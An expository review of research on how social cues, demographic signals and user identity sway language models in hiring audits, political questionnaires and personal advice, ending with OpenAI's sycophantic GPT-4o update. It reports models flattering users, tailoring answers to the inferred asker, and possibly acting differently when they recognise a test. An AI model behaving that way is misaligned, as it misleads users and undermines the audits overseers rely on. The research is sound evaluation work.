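Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious, and it misleads as a measure of how differently the models value the candidates. But an airline with one vacancy may well tell its model to choose, and whatever breaks the tie then decides who gets the job. If the airline instead lets the model report a tie and has a person decide, the forced-choice result doesn't apply. A test of a colleague's influence should therefore offer the model the same options as the real system. Arlinghaus and colleagues required GPT-4o to name one pilot, so their experiment doesn't show how often the model would have called the two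 pilots equal after a single partner disagreed.

### Different cues for the same group

Most audits signal race with names, but explicit statements, dialect and earlier conversations can also signal a user's race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares these cues using 14.8 million prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, and whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions for which the user's race and gender should make no difference.

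In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users while another showed a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, an audit with a single cue would have contradicted the direction that most cues showed. These figures don't show how large the differences were. With so many prompts, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Name-based cues mostly showed little difference between groups.

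The researchers also measured how each cue changed the answers to individual questions. These changes correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users when the type of cue was the same, but at only about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group. The answers therefore depended more on how a prompt signaled race than on which race it signaled.

One reason is that models often miss the intended signal. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users as Black in 99.3% of prompts that stated their race, 9% to 36% of prompts that used a name, and under 2% of prompts that included earlier conversations. Vohra and Ravikiran relied on names and didn't check whether their models associated those names with a race, so weak cues could partly explain why they found so little effect.

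Cues also change the prompt in other ways. Earlier conversations make it longer and introduce new topics, and translating a question into a dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary. OLMo 2 never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. Such a difference can harm people who write in the dialect, but it doesn't show that the model was responding to race.

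Experiments on authority have the same problem. Researchers have represented authority with a panel of professors, a "verified source," an attending physician and the name McKinsey, and each of these suggests something besides rank. McKinsey, for example, is a particular company with a reputation. To draw conclusions about authority, a tester should use several such cues, check that the model can identify who outranks whom, and report results for each cue separately. The same applies to cues about peers, which might be a list of votes, a chat transcript or a sentence reporting what the group thinks.

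### Can an audit rank models?

Sound audits may still differ on which model is the most biased. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of gender bias on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Eight of the tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (Kendall's W of 0.07, where 1 is complete agreement).

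The direction of gender bias depended on the test format. Models mostly favored women when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates or make a decision about a person, but they tended to follow traditional stereotypes when they wrote freely. An auditor could therefore describe the same model as biased for or against women, depending on the task.

Some of the disagreement comes from imprecision, because each test used only 12 to 40 questions. To check whether the models were too similar to rank, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller ones. Several tests then gave more consistent results across the two halves of their questions, but the tests still didn't agree with each other. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things, though with so few models they could have missed a weak agreement.

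Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that the choice of model can matter far more than the detail being tested. They compared 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model plus settings such as whether reasoning is on. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But one configuration chose the high dose of an opioid for a white male patient in 6% of its responses, while another chose it for the same patient in 93%. An airline that switches models therefore needs to repeat its test for deference to colleagues.

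### Two changes at once in a sycophancy test

Sycophancy tests can also change more than their designers intend. SycEval, a widely known benchmark, compares objections that a user raises before the model answers with objections raised afterward, and reports that models give in more often to the early ones. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the two versions also differ in what the objection says. At the two mildest levels of pressure, the early objection names an answer ("I think the answer is B"), while the late one only says that the model is wrong.

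Researchers added the missing version of the test, a late objection that names an answer, and tried it on three small open models in five combinations of model and task. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both the early and late objections named an answer, models followed the early one less often in three of the five combinations, the opposite of what SycEval reports.

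The placement of a formatting instruction also mattered. Tests often tell the model to reply with only a letter so that a program can grade the answer. On the same 36 questions, moving this instruction from the objection to the original question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5 3B gave in by 19 percentage points and lowered the rate for Qwen3 4B by 8. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, and the sample was small, but the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

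A colleague's remark that comes after the model's first choice usually names the other candidate. A control that only asks "Are you sure?" therefore leaves out both the colleague and the candidate's name. Hu and Qu's no-source control solves this problem. Anchors need a similar comparison, because telling the model that a price is too low differs from suggesting $78 in more than force.

Rewording a question shows how much of a result depends on such details. *SyPS* (2026) scores a model by the share of pairs of wordings of the same question in which it is sycophantic under one wording but not the other. If it is sycophantic under two of four wordings, the verdicts differ in four of the six pairs, for a score of 0.67. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) uses rewording as a baseline for comparing languages. All ten models had lower stereotype scores in seven other languages than in English,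 but only the drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili clearly exceeded the effect of rewording the English questions. An airline could likewise check whether a colleague's remark changes more decisions than a harmless rewording of the job description does.

### Do models recognize the test?

Test recognition occurs when a model identifies that it is being tested, and perhaps for what. It could make an audit misleading if the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, looked for this effect in the pronouns that six open models used for people with features such as a mustache or long hair. Some prompts mentioned gender or gave explicit instructions, as bias tests often do, and others did neither. The more test-like prompts made the models use "they" more and "he" less.

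This doesn't establish that the models recognized a test. One prompt asks which word comes to mind and another asks which gendered pronoun comes to mind, so it's natural for the answers to differ. Gao and Kreiss use "testing mode" to mean a change in behavior, not a distinct internal state.

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a ranking request it had received and asked what the request was for. Some probes listed possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and others let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often models described the request as a test of fairness or bias, and how often they had ranked all four applications equally.

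| The four applications | What the names or details signal | All tied | Called a test, from a list | Called a test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical | One group, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different in quality | Four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different in quality | One group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models declared ties just as often for applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood as for those who differed in a racial cue, so the ties in the first row don't show that models recognize a test of racial bias and hide their preferences. A tie is also the correct answer for identical applications. Because these ties don't show whether the models have a racial preference, the researchers used only the disguised applications to estimate bias in rankings.

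The table also shows that giving models a list of purposes prompted them to choose "a test of fairness". They chose it for 74% of the requests in the last row, which contained no racial comparison, but described almost none of those requests that way in their own words. A tester who wants to measure whether models recognize a test should therefore ask an open question and include ordinary requests as a baseline. Even then, the answer shows only what a model infers when asked, and the model may not have considered the question while ranking the applicants.

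Tests of peers and anchors can be just as easy to recognize. A prompt in which eight colleagues unanimously choose the weaker candidate resembles Asch's experiment, and one that mentions a wheel of fortune resembles Tversky and Kahneman's. Recognition could change the result in either direction, since a model might resist the group to pass the test or conform because people in Asch's experiment did. Testers can make recognition less likely by placing the remark among ordinary notes, using pilots with realistic differences, and letting the colleague be right in some cases. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that realism can also bring out effects of race and gender in hiring that simple prompts miss.

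### Answers that suit the auditor

A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be running the test. Studies that give language models political questionnaires usually find that the models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether this lean depends on who seems to be asking. They gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. The questions stayed the same, but some prompts began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

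The main comparison used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats.

| Who is asking | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Nobody identified | 70% to 77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, while the progressive one raised it by only 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters.

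A ceiling explains part of this asymmetry, since a model that starts at 75% can rise by at most 25 points. The two shifts are closer in size when measured in log-odds. A rise from 75% to 90% triples the odds and a fall from 75% to 30% divides them by seven, so the fall is less than twice as large as the rise on that scale.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models already assume a left-leaning questioner when the prompt doesn't identify one. In a separate test with an open question, 94% of the models' responses described the likely questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions, the models chose the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% with the progressive introduction and 19% with the conservative introduction.

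The evidence that this assumption causes the usual left lean is weaker. If the models leaned left mainly because they were tailoring their answers to an academic, the answers should change noticeably when someone else asks. But they stayed about the same when the prompt described the questioner as a student doing homework. They moved slightly to the right for a retiree or an "ordinary American," by less than a tenth as much as for the conservative Republican. The models clearly adapt to a user's stated politics, but most of their left lean remains when the user seems to be an ordinary person.

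The models may also have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes. Their strongest reply is that models expected a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained no introduction. However, this shows only what the models reported about the questioner and doesn't explain why their answers changed.

A test of social cues should treat the person asking as another factor. A prompt about two pilots might come from a recruiter, the head of the airline, a researcher or the colleague who made the remark. If the model follows the remark only when that colleague is also the user, it is deferring to the user and not to colleagues in general. A prompt that doesn't identify the user can't separate these possibilities, because the model may guess who is asking. The tester can vary the user and the remark independently,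 and include the kind of user who will send the real requests.

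## Do the measured effects hold for real decisions?

An airline that measures a colleague's influence on a model in a test wants to know whether the result will hold when its recruiters use the model. This is a question of external validity, the extent to which an effect measured in an experiment holds for other cases, settings and systems. Social scientists have long disagreed about the external validity of their surveys, because people may not act in a real decision as they say they would in an invented one.

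### Swiss citizenship votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let voters decide who could become a citizen. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted on each one by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) reports a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Respondents judged invented applicants described by seven attributes that closely matched those on the leaflets, such as country of origin, education and language skills. This let the researchers compare each attribute's effect in the survey with its effect on the real votes.

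Each respondent saw one of five formats, assigned at random, which described applicants in a paragraph (a vignette) or in a table, singly or in pairs. In one paired format, respondents had to choose between the two applicants. A separate group of students and staff at a university in Zurich also saw that format. The results table compares 21 effects with those in the real votes.

| Format | Average difference | Largest difference | Respondents who accepted everyone |
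|---|---|---|---|
| Pair in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Pair in paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Pair in a table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | not possible |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| University group, forced choice | 7 points | 28 points | not possible |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best format reproduced this penalty almost exactly. This match is stronger evidence than the 2-point average, because most other attributes had little effect on the real votes, so they were easier to match.

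Respondents who read about one applicant in a paragraph, the format most like the leaflets, showed no clear effect of origin. Most of them accepted every applicant, so Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that they paid less attention when they had nothing to compare. The university group also showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, so asking the wrong people can hide a real effect too.

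Even the best format predicted that 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. A conjoint experiment can therefore estimate how much an attribute matters and still be wrong about how many people will succeed.

### A worse match in German hiring

Forster and Neugebauer (2024) found much less agreement in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. They sent 3,002 invented applications to German firms offering apprenticeships, then eight weeks later asked the same firms to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey. The applicants differed in ethnicity, a sensitive attribute, and in whether they had dropped out of college, a less sensitive one.

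The survey results corresponded poorly to the firms' real responses for both attributes. Filtering out respondents who tended to give socially acceptable answers or who made little effort didn't improve the match. Only 16% of the firms completed the survey, though they resembled the full sample in size and location. Möller and Petzold report in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* that such comparisons have produced very mixed results overall.

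Part of this problem doesn't apply to language models. A person filling in a survey knows that nobody will get the job, but a model receives only the prompt and whatever its tools return. If the test uses exactly the same input and settings as the real system, it measures the same behavior that occurs in real use. In practice, test inputs usually differ from real ones in both the cases and the material around them, and some of those differences may reveal that the case is a test.

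### The mix of cases

Suppose a colleague's remark raises a pilot's chance of selection by 30 percentage points in close cases and by 2 points in clear ones. If half of the test cases are close, the average effect is

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16 points

If only a tenth of the airline's real cases are close, it is

0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 points

The model treats each kind of case the same way in both calculations. Both averages are correct, but only the second predicts what will happen at the airline.

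De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) show in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that the same problem affects published AMCEs. In their review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018, 88% of conjoint studies made every level of each attribute equally likely, which produces many unrealistic profiles. In one voting experiment, two-thirds of the invented Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of 296 real Republican legislators.

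That experiment had found that gender made almost no difference to congressional candidates, with an effect of −0.09 points for women. When de la Cuesta and colleagues used the mix of attributes found among real legislators, the effect was −1.98 points with the Republican mix and +5.69 with the Democratic mix. For presidential candidates, the mix hardly mattered, because the effect of gender depended little on a candidate's other attributes. An attribute's AMCE changes with the mix only if the attribute interacts with others in it.

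The two congressional figures are less certain than they look. They come from experiments simulated with a regression fitted to the original answers. When the researchers reweighted the original answers instead, the effects had the same directions but much wider intervals. For congressional and presidential candidates together, both intervals included zero.

An airline can avoid the problem by taking a random sample of past applications and randomizing only the remark. If it has already run a test in which half the cases were close, it can reweight the results. Each close case gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and each clear case a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. This costs precision, which the effective sample size measures:

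(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For 1,000 cases, this is 1,000² / 1,640, or about 610. Running past applications repeatedly without a remark would show how many real cases are close.

Some researchers now test models on realistic mixes of cases. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), for example, uses large-scale employment data to pair vacancies with plausible applicants. By contrast, the finding that eight colleagues reversed 99.9% of GPT-4o's choices comes from four pilot profiles.

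### Realistic details in hiring prompts

Employers also give a model information about themselves, and Karvonen and Marks tested whether this changes the model's decisions. They started from two earlier tests in which telling models not to discriminate had removed nearly all bias. One test used real résumés from information technology workers, with only the names changed. Karvonen and Marks kept the instructions against bias and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

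With the simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. Adding details about Meta raised it to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when these models answered only yes or no. Wherever bias appeared, it favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

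The three commercial models showed no measurable racial gap when they reasoned in writing first, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. They suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gap, but removing those statements made little difference.

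Asking for only the top 10% may widen the gap partly by putting more applicants near the threshold, where a name can more easily change the decision. If so, the simple test failed to detect a bias that was already present without the new instruction. The larger gap would still be real for an employer who uses that standard.

Later studies have found mixed results. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favored women when judging Japanese-style résumés for Japanese companies, even when told to ignore the candidate's name and gender. That supports the finding that instructions against bias are unreliable. But in *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions and found little or no bias from names, including those associated with Indian castes. Most of Karvonen and Marks's prompts lacked detailed job descriptions,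 which they list as a limitation.

Gao and colleagues included the real employer's name, the job title and the location in their prompts, and no model had a racial gap above about 3 points. So a company's name and location are not always enough to produce a large bias. The studies used different models and résumés, so they can't show which detail matters most. They do show that testing with a simple prompt can badly underestimate an effect, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

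None of these experiments tested a colleague's remark, but the same could happen with one. A careers page that praises trust between colleagues might increase the remark's influence, while one that promises to hire on merit alone might reduce it.

### From a prompt to a hiring system

Roy and colleagues argue that an employer should judge the whole configured system, including its prompts, permissions and output format, not just the model. They compared six output formats and found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the model compared candidates with each other, the results depended on the order in which the candidates were presented.

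Most commercial systems also have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before each request. These instructions can greatly change how much a cue affects a decision. In the ABxLab shopping experiment, telling models that the user distrusted experts nearly removed the effect of expert labels.

A short test prompt usually puts the colleague's remark close to the question. In a real system, the remark might be in an email the model retrieves through search, or in the middle of a long file. Models were worse at taking a speaker's motives into account in long video transcripts than in short descriptions, so they may also handle a biased colleague's remark worse in a long file. If another model summarizes the file first, the summary could leave the remark out, or turn "a colleague prefers her" into "she comes highly recommended," which sounds like a fact about the candidate.

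So an overall test result isn't enough to find the source of a problem. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that scores for the final output can hide failures at earlier stages. The airline should therefore record what each stage passes to the next and check where the remark changes or disappears.

Human review may reduce the effect but won't necessarily remove it. Suppose recruiters choose between two candidates and follow the model's recommendation 90% of the time. A recommendation then raises a candidate's chance of being hired from 10% to 90%, or by 80 percentage points. If the remark changes a candidate's chance of being recommended by 4.8 points on average, it changes their chance of being hired by 4.8 × 0.8, or about 3.8 points. The effect would be larger if recruiters overrule the model less often in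 close cases, where the remark has most of its effect. Recruiters who read the remark may also respond to it directly.

Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which biased recommendations from language models changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés. Reading the model's reasons may not help reviewers much in spotting the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

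### When the model changes

A test result can also become outdated. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored white applicants, but GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, favored Black applicants by 0.61 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. An employer who kept a correction for GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias after switching to GPT-4o mini would have increased the bias toward Black applicants.

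Switching to a smaller model can matter as much as an update. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B favored Black applicants by 3.01 points, while the gap in the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, was 0.16 points and could be due to chance. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show that size was the cause.

Results can change even without a new model, because applicants, vacancies and recruiters' habits change. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined about 497,000 records from the partly automated hiring service of Barcelona's city council, covering September 2017 to September 2022. The fairness results varied over those five years, so an audit at a single point in time could have been misleading.

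### Are artificial tests good enough?

The main argument for artificial tests is that they separate a remark's effect from the quality of the candidates who receive one, which hiring records do not. A tester can also run them cheaply before the system is released, without risking harm to real applicants. If the airline had waited for evidence from live hiring, some pilots would already have lost jobs because of the fault.

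*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong correlation between bias measured on synthetic text and on real text. This supports using synthetic text to compare effects more than to estimate their size, because correlated effects aren't necessarily equally large.

The argument against artificial tests is that they can precisely measure the wrong thing. Vohra and Ravikiran found that results may depend on the format of the question, and that models often identify transparent tests when asked about them. The risk is greater when the test doesn't involve a decision. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) had eight models estimate how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. The models then scored applicants who were identical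 except for their surnames for jobs, fellowships and similar opportunities.

Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, yet the surnames had almost no effect on its decisions. In five of the eight models, equivalence tests ruled out a difference in decisions above 0.10 standard deviations. Across the models, the strength of the association between surnames and status correlated only 0.20 with its effect on decisions, though eight models are too few for a precise estimate. Similarly, a model's stated trust in a senior partner may be a poor predictor of whether it will follow the partner's advice.

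Tests of commercial products avoid some of these problems. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) submitted invented résumés to products including Microsoft's Copilot, so its tests covered any instructions and processing built into them. Records from real systems can also reveal harms that a test of one decision would miss. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied employers that used the same hiring vendor, pymetrics, and found that more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent. If many airlines used one model that overvalued the same reference, that error could affect a pilot's applications to all of them.

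### What would validate a test of social cues?

The evidence an airline needs depends on whether it wants to claim only the direction of an effect or also its size. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) studied a related question, whether models can replace people in conjoint surveys. They repeated six published studies with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models sometimes reproduced the direction of an effect but did poorly on its size. Similarly, showing that a colleague's remark helps a candidate in both the test and the real system would not validate an estimate of 4.8 points.

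A better check would be to run copies of incoming applications through the complete system, with and without the remark, while recruiters keep using the ordinary output. The airline should record its prediction beforehand. If the artificial test predicted an effect of 4.8 points and the effect in the copies is about 5, the test was accurate for this model and this mix of cases. If the effect is 15 points, something in the workflow is amplifying it. Assuming the remark changes 8% of decisions in one direction or the other, the airline would need about 3,000 applications to measure the net effect to within 1 point.

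Measuring the effect on actual hiring requires an experiment on the live system. For a random half of the applications that come with a remark, the system could hide the remark from the model but still show it to the recruiters. Any systematic difference in who gets hired would be due to how the remark influenced the model. If about half of these candidates are normally hired, the airline would need roughly 5,400 of them for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.8 percentage points. Few airlines hire that many pilots, so most would have to pool their results or rely on the test with copies.

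Neither experiment would show whether ignoring the remark was right. To find out, the airline would have to track the pilots it hired and check whether those the colleague preferred performed better than expected from their files alone.

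## What do these experiments miss about sycophancy in deployed systems?

Audits and conjoint experiments measure how a short cue changes a discrete decision. A model could pass the airline's test by ignoring the colleague's remark about the two pilots, and still tell the head of recruitment every week that her interview questions are excellent. The experiments would miss this praise because it doesn't change a decision and isn't caused by any single sentence in the prompt.

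### Praise where there is no right answer

Most requests for personal advice have no correct answer for a model to abandon, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, measured how far a reply protects the user's "face," the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the positive self-image that people try to keep up in a conversation. They call excessive protection social sycophancy. Their test, ELEPHANT, compares models' answers to 3,027 personal questions with human-written answers, using GPT-4o to label both.

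| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

These averages cover eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the human answers are a rough standard. One human answer tells the user to end a relationship, which is direct but not obviously good advice. The first row shows that models offer comfort far more often than people do, but not how much of that comfort is excessive.

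The researchers had a clearer standard for a fifth behavior, siding with a user who is in the wrong. They took 2,000 posts about personal conflicts from the Reddit forum that Karvonen and colleagues also used. The top comment on each post found the poster at fault, but the models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average. One poster had left bags of trash on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable.

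A model can rank very differently on ELEPHANT than on tests of whether models change their answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT, but SycEval, which measures changed answers, had ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy as people perceive it. In three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on up to 30 statements. The researchers grouped statements that tended to receive similar ratings and kept eight, which cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Chatbots told to flatter the user scored higher on all three than chatbots told to challenge the user.

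That comparison used extreme chatbots, so it doesn't show that the scale can detect a mild change between two versions of a product. A chatbot also scores higher on the scale for supporting the user's view, even if the user is right. Participants who saw more sycophancy in a chatbot also tended to see more empathy, so training a model to score lower may make it colder too.

Replies that look equally agreeable may also have different causes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed Google's Gemma 2 to give way out of warmth, a wish for approval or a fear of conflict. A judge model that read only the replies identified the right motive 57.8% of the time, while a simple classifier identified it perfectly from Gemma's internal activity. The result shows that two models with the same score could need different fixes, but not that ordinary models have these motives,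 because the researchers put them in the prompts.

### Long histories and stored memories

A test prompt usually contains one case, but a chatbot may have months of conversation with its user, or a stored summary of it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real histories from 38 American students. For two weeks, the students used the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, for their everyday questions. Each student averaged 90 questions and about 34,000 tokens of text.

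The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full history, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history.

| | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
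|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

The control condition gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length. These raised the rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the effect of a real history in those two models therefore came from having any long text in the prompt.

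The memory result is hard to attribute to the profile alone, because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Pairing the instruction with an uninformative profile would separate the two effects.

They also asked the students how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. A history brought the explanations closer to a student's views only if the model could infer the student's politics from it. In those cases, the match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. An audit that states the user's politics in one sentence doesn't test whether the model can infer them, so it may overstate the effect on users who rarely mention politics.

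### Users who choose what to tell

In an experiment, the tester chooses what information the model gets, whereas real users describe their own situation, usually from one side, and add details when they dislike the answer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

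The grader found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. Pushback wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the conversations could explain this gap. For example, people pushed back more in conversations about relationships, but these made up only 12% of the total and, by Anthropic's figures, could account for only about 1 of the 9 percentage points.

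The definition of sycophancy is a bigger problem for this comparison. Among other things, the grader checked whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and a model can fail this check only if somebody challenges it. The scripted pushback that Yang and colleagues used avoids the first problem, because every model faces the same pressure. But their user keeps pushing back whatever the model replies, while a real user might be persuaded, add a new grievance or leave.

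### Cues that nobody randomized

A conjoint experiment can measure the effects of only the attributes its designers included, and consumer products add influences that outside researchers can't see. For example, a company may add its own instructions and memory features, or route some questions to another model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through an API and so bypassed the consumer product.

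Klem and Peters sent the same Reddit conflicts to four models both ways and collected 57,000 replies. The table shows the share they classified as sycophantic, averaged over four measures.

| | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

One of the four measures is a paired test in which the model judges the same conflict twice, once as each person tells it. The model counts as sycophantic if it judges the user not at fault both times. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43.0% on the website. However, the models could answer only that the user was or wasn't at fault, so a model that blamed neither person would also count as sycophantic.

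The experiment can't show which feature of the websites caused the difference, but it supports Roy and colleagues' advice to test the whole configured system.

### Harm that users don't notice

Most of the experiments on peers, authority and anchors score the model's answer, but sycophancy can also harm the person who reads it, even if that person is pleased with the conversation. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases, the conversations undermined users' ability to make decisions, and those users initially rated them positively.

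Klem and Peters also cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by the ELEPHANT team, which found that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to behave prosocially and more dependent on it. These effects rarely show up in conversation logs. Anthropic notes that it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead of Claude.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

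A live experiment did not catch the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal for reinforcement learning based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

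If that is right, the cause was partly an interaction between the changes, which testing one change at a time can miss. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe an experiment that removed the changes one by one.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' apparent approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

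The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time.

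A/B tests have the external validity that artificial experiments lack because they are run on real users of the real product. OpenAI's A/B tests missed the sycophancy because they measured whether people liked the answers. A simple artificial test that compared how often the old and new versions praised a bad plan might have exposed the problem, if OpenAI had made it a condition of release. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioral problems could block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

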